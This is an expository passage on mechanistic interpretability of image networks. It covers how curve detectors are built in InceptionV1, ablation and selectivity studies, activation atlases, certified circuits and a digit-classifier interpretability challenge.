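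For more control, the group drew curves at many orientations and radii, and the best of them raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. The units respond to a wide range of radii, and a shape's fill and colour make little difference. A tightly curved arc excites a unit over a wider range of orientations than a shallow one because the tight arc itself turns through more orientations, up to a full circle, which contains all of them.

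A straight edge can also partially excite a unit in a narrow range of orientations, so the units might respond to any shape with the right orientation, curved or not. The group tested this with drawings of angles. A unit responded when one side of the angle matched part of its preferred curve, and responded most when both sides did. Each step of rounding off the corner raised the maximum activation. The weak response to edges and angles therefore looks like a side effect of detecting curves.

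The drawings also showed that some barely visible changes in orientation or radius moved the activation by several standard deviations, so "curve detector" describes the units' general behaviour better than their response to any particular image. Short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, unexpectedly increase the response. The group considered several explanations, including the spokes of wheels and a shortcut in how the network builds line detectors, but did not clearly favour any of them.

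### From edges to curves

The group traced the computation from the first layer, conv2d0. Many of its units are Gabor filters, which detect edges. They usually come in pairs with opposite weights. For example, a filter with rows (-1, 0, 1) gives 3 on a patch with a bright right edge and 0 on the reversed patch. Its partner, with rows (1, 0, -1), gives 0 on the first patch and 3 on the second.

The next layer, conv2d1, has 1×1 filters, so it can combine only units at the same position. A unit that gives both partners a weight of 1 outputs 3 on either patch, so it detects a vertical edge whichever side is bright. Many conv2d1 units work this way and also combine filters with similar orientations, which makes them less sensitive to the edge's exact position.

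In conv2d2, 3×3 filters combine these edges across neighbouring positions. Several edges in a row form a longer line, and edges that turn slightly from one position to the next form a tiny curve. About a quarter of the units in this layer prefer lines. The layer's curve detectors have weaker responses, called echoes, to curves turned by 180 degrees. The early curve detectors in mixed3a, which build on these lines and tiny curves, still have echoes, but the ten curve detectors in mixed3b do not.

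The mixed3b units take most of their input from the early curve and line detectors in mixed3a, through 5×5 grids of weights. Olah and colleagues found that a mixed3b unit has strong positive weights to early curve detectors with a similar orientation, and that these weights are laid out in the shape of the unit's preferred curve. The unit thus responds to smaller curves that touch its preferred curve at each point along it, which they call tangent curves. The weights along the curve are negative for early detectors with the opposite orientation.

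A simplified example shows what the negative weights contribute. Suppose a unit detects arches (∩), and its inputs are small arches and small bowls (∪). Its weights are 1 for small arches and −1 for small bowls at each of five positions: the middle three in one row and the two ends of the row below.

An arch that passes through all five positions makes the small-arch detector output 1 at each, for a sum of 5. A straight line along the upper row resembles an arch and a bowl equally, so suppose both detectors output 0.4 all along it. Three of the weighted positions lie on the line, so the sum is (3 × 0.4) − (3 × 0.4) = 0, compared with 1.2 without the negative weights.

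Suppose a bowl has its lowest part on those three positions. At each one, the small-bowl detector outputs 1 and the small-arch detector has an echo of 0.3. The sum is 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the echo disappears.

The real weights are more finely graded. The left side of an arch rises and its right side falls, so a small curve tilted to the left fits one side better than the other. Early detectors whose orientation differs slightly from the curve's often have larger weights on the side where they fit better.

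This account leaves out many small weights. Each mixed3b unit is connected to many other units, and Olah and colleagues don't know what a lot of these do. Researchers usually inspect the largest weights first, and according to *Visualizing Weights*, nobody knows how much the small ones contribute to the computation.

### Rotated copies with rotated weights

The group did not have to work out ten separate circuits, because the ten units are approximately rotated copies of one another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this kind of symmetry with the equation

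f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is a patch of the image, g is a rotation, and f(x) is the list of the ten units' activations. Rotating the patch by one step moves every activation to the next unit in the list. The weights have a matching symmetry:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where a is an early unit at some position, b is a later unit, and T rotates both. For example, take the weight that connects a small arch directly above the centre to the large arch detector. A quarter turn clockwise changes the arches into curves that bulge to the right, and moves the small one from above the centre to the right of it. The weight between the rotated pair is the same.

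Sixteen grids of weights, 400 weights in all, connect four early curve detectors to four late ones, with the detectors in each set spaced 90 degrees apart. If the symmetry is exact, four of these grids, or 100 weights, are enough to describe all 16. Olah and colleagues picked four detectors with clean weights and even spacing to illustrate this. Rohin Shah estimates in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of AI safety research, that symmetry reduces the amount to understand in the whole curve circuit by a factor of about 50.

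In real families, one unit may have slightly different connections from the rest, or a rotation may be missing, and anyone who assumes the units are exact rotated copies will overlook such exceptions. Researchers also have to find the families first, which can mean going through a layer unit by unit.

To test a prediction based on this symmetry, the group trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because they did not try to tune it. But its version of mixed3b still developed curve detectors, along with families that detect object boundaries, sharp bulges and parted fur, as in InceptionV1. The design guaranteed rotated copies, but it did not guarantee that any of them would detect curves.

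Later units combine the rotated copies of a curve detector. A circle detector has positive weights to curve detectors of every orientation, each at the position where its curve would lie on the circle. It therefore responds about equally to the circle however the image is rotated. InceptionV1 repeats this arrangement at different scales, with small curves forming small circles in mixed3a and larger curves forming larger circles in mixed4a.

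### Connections that pass through other layers

The 5×5 filters in mixed3b don't act directly on mixed3a. Between them lies a bottleneck layer, whose units often mix unrelated features, so their weights are hard to read. Researchers therefore multiply the two sets of weights together:

E(i → o) = Σ_b W_1(i → b) · W_2(b → o)

The sum runs over the bottleneck units b and is repeated for each position in the filter. The results, called expanded weights, give the effect unit i would have on unit o if the ReLU between them did nothing. All the curve weights that Olah and colleagues show are expanded weights.

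Expanded weights can be badly wrong when the ReLU matters. For example, the unit that detects an edge with either side bright has two inputs, whose pixel weights in each row are (-1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, -1). It gives both inputs a weight of 1, so its expanded weights in each row are (0, 0, 0). From these weights, the unit appears to ignore the image, but it outputs 3 on either edge.

*Visualizing Weights* reports the same kind of cancellation in InceptionV1. Unit 345 in mixed3b detects boundaries between a finely detailed area and a smooth one, whichever side each is on. A unit two layers back contributes strongly in both cases, but its expanded weights to unit 345 largely cancel. One remedy is to compute how strongly the later unit depends on the earlier one for a particular image. This keeps the ReLUs in the calculation, but the result, unlike the weights, applies only to that image.

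### Writing the weights by hand

If the account of the curve circuit is right, someone should be able to build curve detectors from it without training a network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021). According to Shah, one member of the group set the weights without looking at the original network, and the result had around 50,000 parameters. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors.

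The group then showed both networks the same drawn curves. The hand-written units responded roughly as the trained ones did across a range of orientations and radii. Unlike the trained units, however, they were not robust to changes in colour and texture.

Some of the missing robustness may come from connections that the simple account leaves out. In InceptionV1, units that detect a change of colour across a line excite the line detectors, whatever the two colours are, while units that detect a change of colour along the line inhibit them. For example, these connections help the network detect a line between two areas of equal brightness.

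The test is demanding because the program needs a number for every weight, and a vague idea of how curve detection works would not supply those numbers. It shows that the algorithm can produce units that respond correctly to curves. It can't show that the trained units do nothing else, because two sets of weights can produce the same responses to every drawn curve but different responses to photographs, as the problems with colour and texture show.

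### Detectors for changes in detail

People who expect to find curve detectors may be too ready to see them, but this is less of a concern for a family of units that the group did not expect. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 such units in mixed3a, which respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and a smooth or blurred area on the other. The photographs that activate them typically show a sharp object, such as the mesh of a microphone, against an out-of-focus background. But the units also respond to the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, so they don't respond only to blur.

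The group tested the units with drawn patterns, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 units covered the full circle.

The weights suggest that the network builds such a unit by placing units for fine detail on one side and units for smooth areas on the other. Another possible design would combine earlier units that already respond to a change in detail in some direction. Factorising the inputs from conv2d2 reduced them to two weighted combinations of units, one responding to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation. Each detector gives the two combinations weights of opposite sign on opposite sides, and these patterns rotate from one detector to the next. At least one input unit doesn't fit this account neatly, since it already responds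 to contrasts between textures.

In mixed3b, the detectors mainly contribute to units that detect object boundaries. Eight of the 20 units most strongly connected to the detectors detect boundaries of some kind. These eight usually respond regardless of which side has the fine detail, and they combine the change in detail with other cues such as edges and changes of colour.

### Cars and dogs' heads

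Features in deeper circuits are easier to name. Unit 447 in mixed4c detects cars, with input from three mixed4b units that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights are positive for windows near the top of the filter and for wheels near the bottom. *Visualizing Weights* illustrates this layout by treating the weights at each position as a direction and optimising an image for each one. In the resulting grid, windows appear above wheels.

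The layout predicts that an upside-down car will excite the unit less, which photographs alone wouldn't suggest because they nearly always show cars the right way up. The four-unit circuit is only part of how InceptionV1 recognises cars. It leaves out other car detectors in the same part of the network, and the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mostly detect dogs.

Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit for dogs' heads across four layers. It has separate sets of units for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Later units combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. This surprised the researchers, because the network could more simply have detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They add that more direct connections also carry information about parts of the head, so the two mirrored pathways don't account for the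 whole response.

### A catalogue of the first five layers

The group sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b, into families such as lines, curves, textures, colour contrasts and boundaries. For each unit, they looked at optimised images, photographs, and connections to the layers before and after. Some circuits were very simple. For example, one mixed3a unit detects the absence of colour. Nearly all its large weights are negative weights from colour detectors, so it is most active when none of those detectors are active.

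The catalogue is much less thorough than the work on curves. The researchers spent only a few minutes on many of the units, and they describe the families as provisional. They suspect that some families reflect real divisions in the network, while others are just convenient. They found many units in mixed3b hard to classify, including some that seem to be a step towards detecting parts of animals but still respond to many other things.

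The evidence for the ten curve detectors is far stronger because it comes from four methods with different weaknesses. An optimised image may be unnatural, a set of photographs may contain clocks wherever it contains curves, and a drawing may be too simple. Weights can't be affected by an unlucky choice of images, but a researcher can misread them by misnaming the input units. A mistaken description would have to go undetected by all four methods. Their agreement is still somewhat weaker evidence than four separate confirmations, because the same group applied every method and relied partly on optimised images to name the inputs.

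The group also chose an unusually favourable case. The ten units they studied are about a thousandth of those in InceptionV1, and the work took months instead of the week they expected. They argue that not every family needs this much work, because optimised images and photographs usually reveal a family's main function at a glance. This may be true for experts looking at early layers. But in the prediction experiments, people who had seen such images often couldn't tell which of two less extreme photographs would excite a unit more.

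### The same units in other networks

Spending months on ten units would be more worthwhile if other networks contained the same units. The group found curve detectors in every image network they examined in detail, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also found some of InceptionV1's early features in networks trained to recognise places instead of ImageNet's categories.

Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal in 2020. Units in two networks can respond to the same photographs but detect different things. For example, one might detect fur and the other dogs' bodies. Olah and colleagues argue that researchers should first establish what the units detect in each network, and then check that similar weights connect them.

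The detectors for changes in detail come closer to that standard. The group found them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network, compared with about 33% in InceptionV1. It also factorised the weights leading to these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, it found one combination of units for high frequencies and one for low frequencies, with nearly opposite weights.

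The same two-part structure appeared in networks without a bottleneck. This answers the objection that the bottleneck in InceptionV1 might have made the structure look cleaner than it is. InceptionV1's curve detectors receive their input through that bottleneck, which forces the weights into a small number of combinations.

All of these networks are convolutional and were trained on photographs, in which sharp objects often stand in front of blurred backgrounds. The group found only three candidate detectors of this kind in an AlexNet trained on images of places. They expect most practical image datasets to produce such units, but accept that an artificial one might not.

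## Removing units and predicting errors

Researchers can tell from InceptionV1's weights how the network computes a curve detector's response, but not how much the network's answers depend on that response. They measure this dependence by ablation, which means fixing a unit's activation at a constant, so that it no longer varies with the image, and recording how much worse the network performs. In one such experiment, Olah removed the unit for right-facing heads, and InceptionV1 then misclassified animals facing right.

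### Choices in an ablation experiment

The constant is usually zero, and the main alternative is the unit's average activation over many images. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared the two in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that setting units to zero did less damage. One possible reason is that a unit with a ReLU often outputs zero anyway, whereas its average may be a value it seldom produces. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest. Setting it to zero changes its output on 10% of images, but setting it to its average of 1 changes its output on all of them.

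Researchers also have to decide how many units to remove at once. Suppose two units both detect stripes and each outputs 5 on a photograph of a zebra. The zebra logit is the sum of their activations, 10, and the only rival is the horse logit, 3. Removing either unit lowers the zebra logit to 5, and the network still predicts "zebra". Removing both lowers it to 0, and the network predicts "horse". Each unit seems unnecessary when tested alone, although the network needs at least one of them to classify this photograph correctly. Recording probabilities instead of predicted classes reveals part of the effect, because removing one unit lowers the probability of "zebra" from 99.9% to 88%.

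*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that several units in a trained network represented the same feature, and that this redundancy protected the network against damage. Some units mattered for most classes, others only for particular classes, and some for none.

After removing units, experimenters normally leave the remaining weights unchanged, because retraining would hide what the original network relied on. Engineers who remove units to make a network smaller often do retrain it, and it recovers much of its accuracy.

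### Selectivity and damage

Units that respond mostly to one class are attractive to study because they seem easy to describe, and one might expect them to matter most. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a class-selectivity index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. A unit that averages 8 on zebras and 2 on everything else scores 6/10, or 0.6. Because the index measures selectivity for classes rather than features, a perfect fur detector that outputs 5 for half of 1,000 classes and 0 for the others scores only 0.33.

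The researchers removed units one at a time from three networks and measured the increase in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had little effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.43, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units raised the loss no more than removing others.

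The negative correlation could come partly from mixing layers. Selectivity rises with depth, and removing units from early layers does more damage, so pooling layers would give a negative correlation even if no single layer had one. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which do well on new images depend less on individual units. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and removed more and more units from each. The five networks that were best on new images withstood this better than the five worst. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or optimising images for them, may be misleading. They added that they didn't measure selectivity for features, so the result may not carry over to units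 such as curve detectors.

### Large losses for a few classes

Average accuracy over all classes can hide a large loss in one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 classes with equally many test images, and removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class from 100% to 50% without affecting the others. The average falls by 50/1,000, or 0.05 percentage points. If removing another unit lowers accuracy on every class by 0.1 points, the average falls by twice as much. The second unit is therefore more important as measured by average accuracy, although removing it makes almost no difference to any particular class.

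Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing single units changed accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, unit 115 in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

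The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will look big partly by chance, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement, removing random directions instead of single units. The worst-affected classes generally lost less accuracy than when single units were removed. Chance affects both measurements, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

In this network, as in Morcos and colleagues' experiments, removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less. But it reduced accuracy more on the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-affected class from a unit's selectivity for each class. On networks not used to train it, the classifier was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

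The averaging argument fits the ImageNet result better than the digit and CIFAR-10 results. With only ten classes, a drop from 100% to 50% accuracy on one class lowers the average by 5 points, which is hard to miss. Redundancy may better explain the results for those two networks. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the finding for single units, but that their results from removing several units together suggested selectivity is mildly beneficial.

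In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of units from a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much damage removing each one alone caused. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing groups on other images, so that chance in the ranking couldn't inflate the results. They scored each class by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to photographs of the class and photographs of everything else, so a network that never predicted "ski resort" would score 50% on ski resorts.

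The four most important units for recognising ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results for larger groups.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against everything else | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

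Other classes followed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's top 20 units left its balanced accuracy at 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Ranking units by removing them one at a time could miss redundant units, but any among the 492 evidently couldn't replace the top 20.

As with the unit for right-facing heads, the damage doesn't confirm what the removed units detect.

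### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that it learned to use. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, investigated this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

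The program averages the selectivity index over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the last. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

A ResNet-18 trained in the usual way on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to about its original level. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy further. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5.

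A selective direction could survive the penalty if the network spread it over several units, none of which is selective alone. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Averaged over the layers, the selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the network still had much of its class information in combinations of units just before the output.

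These results show that a network can do without class-selective units, but ordinary networks may still use them. Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet lost 15 points on bedrooms without its bed unit, although a network trained with the penalty may recognise bedrooms in another way. The results also don't show that networks can do without detectors for features that many classes share, such as the fur detector above, because these can have low class selectivity from the start.

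Selective units may be useful in ways that final accuracy doesn't measure. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that these units are important for learning during the first few passes through the training data. It also describes a follow-up in which Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while penalising it made them more robust to natural disturbances of the image.

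### Predicting mistakes

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to predict an error that nobody has observed. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues did this for InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). An activation atlas is a map of the combinations of activations that occur in a layer. To make one, they ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activations of all the layer's units at one random position in each. They then used a standard method to arrange these lists of numbers on a plane, with similar lists close together. Finally, they divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and optimised an image for each average.

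They also estimated how strongly each list of activations supports a given class. If h is the list of activations at one position, the estimate is

support for class c = h · ∇_h logit_c

which multiplies each activation by the rate at which the logit rises with it and adds up the products. The difference between the estimates for two classes indicates what the network uses to tell them apart.

In the comparison of frying pans and woks, one of the images associated with woks resembled noodles, so the researchers pasted noodles into a corner of a photograph of a frying pan, expecting the network to classify it as a wok. OpenAI, which carried out the project with researchers at Google, reports that added noodles fool the network 45% of the time. A comparison of grey whales with great white sharks suggested that one detector responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white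 teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark".

The baseball is better evidence for the method than the noodles. Someone who had never seen the atlas might guess that noodles suggest a wok, and Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed noodles more often in woks than in frying pans. Someone looking at photographs of sharks would be much less likely to think of a baseball.

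Carter and colleagues report results for ten patches, each tested on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the class the researchers had predicted in about 40% of photographs, or about 50% when the researchers used the most effective corner and size. Some patches succeeded up to 93% of the time. The researchers also pasted in random noise to check that the patches did more than cover up the original object.

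People picked the patches after studying the atlas, so the success rate depends on how many candidates they discarded, which the article doesn't report. It does note that some pairs of classes reveal no useful patch and that some pictures in the atlas have no effect. If people had tried 50 patches and only these ten had worked, the average success rate over all 50 would be about 8%. The experiment shows that an atlas can reveal real weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often predictions based on an atlas are correct.

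Mu and Andreas made similar predictions from their compositional labels for units. They report that people can use the labels to make copy-and-paste images, in which an object from one photograph is pasted into another and changes the network's answer in a predictable way. This shows that such predictions can succeed, but estimating how often they do would require counting every attempt, including the failures.

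A program can also find copy-and-paste errors without anyone interpreting a unit. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) describes an automatic search that reproduced all the successful examples known from earlier work. A successful patch alone therefore doesn't show that someone understands the network. An explanation gains support by leading someone to the patch before the test. The search also doesn't show how often people's predictions fail, because the examples it reproduced were all successes.

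### Extracting subnetworks automatically

Ablation can also mean removing most of a network and checking whether the remainder still does a particular job. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* outlines a method that Hamblin and colleagues introduced in 2022 for finding the circuit behind a single unit. The user chooses the unit and how much of the network to keep. The program scores every kernel, the small grid of weights that connects one unit to another, and keeps those with the highest scores.

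SNIP, a common score, multiplies each weight by the rate at which the output of interest changes with that weight. A weight of 2 and a rate of 0.5 give a score of 1, which is roughly how much the output would change if the weight were 0. This takes far less computation than removing each kernel in turn, but it is approximate because the rate is accurate only for small changes in the weight, and removing a weight may be a large change.

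Other methods look for the circuit behind a concept or a single decision. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, cite work by Rajaram and colleagues that extracted subnetworks for recognising particular concepts and altered the network's predictions by editing them. Their own method starts from one photograph and learns a mask that hides as many pixels as possible while preserving the prediction and the internal activations. The program then runs the masked image through the network, keeps the most active units in each layer, and scores each connection as

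score(s → d) = (sum of the absolute weights from s to d) · (activity of s)

For a photograph of a dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels, and the network's confidence in the right breed rose from 0.26 to 0.53. That increase was measured with the whole network, so it doesn't show that the selected units would be enough on their own. The score also ignores the sign of the weights, so a connection that inhibits the next unit can rank as highly as one that excites it.

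### Certified circuits

Adding, removing or replacing just a few photographs in a set can change the circuits extracted from it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure that keeps only the parts of a circuit that are provably stable under such edits. It works with any extraction method. For image networks, they used methods that score the units in each layer on photographs of one class and keep the highest-scoring fraction.

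The procedure makes 1,000 random versions of the set of photographs, deleting each photograph with probability p, and extracts a circuit from each version. If a unit appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, the procedure certifies it as part of the final circuit. If it is absent from more than a share τ, the procedure certifies it as outside. It makes no decision about the other units and leaves them out as well. The guarantee covers up to r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one photograph and

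r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With the default settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so r is 1 and the guarantee covers a single edit.

The reason is that the procedure deletes the edited photograph from 60% of the versions, so replacing it has no effect on those. At worst, the replacement changes the result in the other 40%. A unit that appeared in more than 95% of the circuits must therefore still appear in more than 55%, which is a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of the versions omit both photographs, so the unit's share could fall to 31%.

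Anani and colleagues state that, with 99.9% confidence, the decision about a certified unit stays the same for every set of photographs within r edits. The arithmetic supports a slightly weaker guarantee, that the unit keeps its majority. Its share could still fall below 95%, and a second run on the edited set might then make no decision about it.

The guarantee covers which units belong to the circuit, but not whether the circuit correctly explains the network. If every photograph of a crocodile shows a riverbank, a riverbank detector could appear in nearly all 1,000 circuits and be certified. Still, the procedure seems to remove some irrelevant units. For digital watches, the certified units responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided ones responded to hands and wrists.

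Anani and colleagues also tested whether the circuits could classify photographs on their own. They extracted circuits for 100 ImageNet classes from a ResNet-101, set all other units to zero, and measured accuracy at the circuit size that gave the best result. Certified circuits reached 95% with about a third of the units. Ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the units, and the complete network reached 78%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of especially difficult photographs, certified circuits reached 94% and the complete network 7%.

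A small part of a network can outperform the whole network here because each circuit is tested only on photographs of its own class. Removing units that support other classes makes the circuit more likely to predict its own class, whatever the photograph shows. A crocodile circuit that classified every image as "crocodile" would score 100% on this test, but only 50% on Bau and colleagues' balanced accuracy.

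## Networks whose correct explanation is known

Even a certified circuit may explain a network wrongly, and nobody knows the correct explanation of a ResNet-101 to check it against. Researchers can instead test their methods on a network whose function someone already knows, so that they can tell whether an interpretation is right. They can write the network's weights by hand, as the OpenAI group did for curve detectors, but a trained network may be much less orderly. They can also train a network on labels that follow a secret rule and ask other people to work out the rule.

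A secret rule is a less reliable answer key than hand-written weights, because the network may have learned the rule only roughly or found another way to get most of the labels right. A solver therefore has to work out both the rule and what the network actually does.

### A digit classifier with a secret rule

Stephen Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) discusses a test of this kind that he had set earlier that year. He argues that much of the progress in reverse-engineering networks has come from networks and tasks that researchers picked themselves, so he chose the task and left others to explain the network. He relabelled every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels square, as 0 or 1. An image was labelled 1 if it was either very similar to or very different from one particular handwritten "1", and 0 if it was in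 between. He measured the difference by L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences between corresponding pixels.

Casper then trained a small convolutional network on these labels, and it classified 95.58% of the test images correctly. Entrants received the network and the digits but not the labels. They also got a few hints, including the picture of the handwritten "1".

To find the rule, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*) focused on the last hidden layer, which has 200 units, and began with combinations of units. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The top two directions accounted for about 90% of the layer's variation, and when they plotted every image along these directions, the images formed a V. Images that the network labelled 0 lay at the corner, and those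 it labelled 1 lay along the two arms.

To find out what the arms represented, they optimised images for several directions in the layer, including the arms, but the results were unclear. Images optimised for the 200 individual units were more useful. Many showed a "1", and others showed its negative, dark where the "1" is bright. The "1" units contributed most to one arm and the negative units to the other.

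The hint image lay at the very end of the first arm. The "0" at the end of the second arm didn't help, but the hint image with its brightness reversed matched that arm's direction. The "0" makes sense in hindsight, because most of its bright pixels lie where a "1" is dark. But it doesn't look like the negative of a "1", and MNIST contains no negatives for a search to find. Here an optimised image was more informative than the strongest dataset example, the opposite of the result in the experiments with people.

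Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out the exact rule by trial and error, comparing candidates with the network's labels and with the images' positions in the PCA plot. They settled on the score

s = Σ_i x_i · (c_i − 0.5)

where x is the image and c is the hint image. The label is 0 if s falls in a middle range and 1 otherwise. This agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. It looks different from Casper's rule but is nearly the same. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every pixel of c is exactly 0 or 1, then

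Σ_i |x_i − c_i| = N − 2s

where N is the number of white pixels in c. For example, let c = (0, 1, 0) and x = (0.2, 0.9, 0). The distance is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. N is 1 and s is −0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35, so N − 2s is also 0.3. A medium score therefore means a medium distance.

### Testing the solution

The rule describes what the network does, but not how. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn proposed that 48 units detect the "1", 31 detect its negative, and 121 do nothing. When they tried to remove the negative detectors by setting them to zero, the network labelled almost every image 1, because these units' contribution to label 1 is below zero when they detect nothing, and setting them to zero raised it.

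They therefore set each unit to its lowest activation on any image. On images closer to the negative, removing the 31 negative detectors reduced agreement with the network's original labels to about 50%, while removing the 48 "1" detectors made almost no difference. On images closer to the "1", the results were reversed.

A stricter test, causal scrubbing, swapped activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Each supposedly useless unit was given its activation on a random image. A detector that should be inactive was given its activation on another image where it should be inactive, and one that should be active was given its activation on an image with a similar score. With all the swaps made at once, the network still gave its original answer for 93% to 94% of images, as long as the scores were within about 1% of each other. The explanation doesn't account for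 the remaining 6% or so.

Casper called the result a clear win and found the causal scrubbing the most convincing part. He regretted giving the picture as a hint, because it let one person find the rule without looking inside the network, though he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. He also stressed that this was a toy problem and that future tests should not be. The solution starts at the layer of 200 units, so it doesn't explain how the convolutional layers compute what those units detect. Answering that kind of question took months for the curve detectors.

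In Casper's other challenge, a transformer classified pairs of numbers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how it did this but not the rule behind the labels, and argued that the network had never learned that rule. Casper accepted the solution with reservations. He concluded that the network seemed to interpolate between nearby examples, and noted that nobody had explained why its mistakes occurred near curved boundaries between regions.

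The unusual rule may also have made the digit network easier to explain. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic describe trying to understand networks trained on MNIST. A network without a hidden layer is fairly simple to analyse, because particular pixels support or inhibit each class, but when they added a single hidden layer, its units seemed inscrutable. The success with Casper's network therefore doesn't extend even to other small networks trained on the same images.

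### Digit classifiers with readable weights

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, made the hidden layer readable by changing its arithmetic. An ordinary hidden unit applies a ReLU to one weighted sum of its inputs. A bilinear unit computes two weighted sums, w_a·x and v_a·x, and multiplies them together. If a class gives hidden unit a the weight u_a, its score is

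Σ_a u_a · (w_a·x) · (v_a·x) = xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i · (e_i·x)²

Here Q is a table that gives the effect of each pair of inputs on the score. Eigendecomposition, a standard operation on such tables, turns Q into a list of patterns e_i, called eigenvectors, each with a strength λ_i, called its eigenvalue. Each pattern can be displayed as an image, and because the patterns contribute to the score separately, a researcher can look at them one at a time.

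Suppose a single bilinear unit computes x_1·x_2. Its patterns are (0.71, 0.71), with strength 0.5, and (0.71, −0.71), with strength −0.5. The first raises the score when the two pixels are alike, and the second lowers it when they differ. For x = (3, 1), the patterns contribute 4 and −1, which add up to 3, the product of the pixels.

No single table can describe a layer of ReLUs in this way, because the set of units that output zero changes from image to image, and each set gives the layer different effective weights. For example, the expanded weights of the unit that detects an edge with either side bright were zero for every pixel. A bilinear unit with w = v = (-1, 0, 1) detects the same edges because it squares its weighted sum, which removes the sign. Its eigendecomposition recovers the edge pattern.

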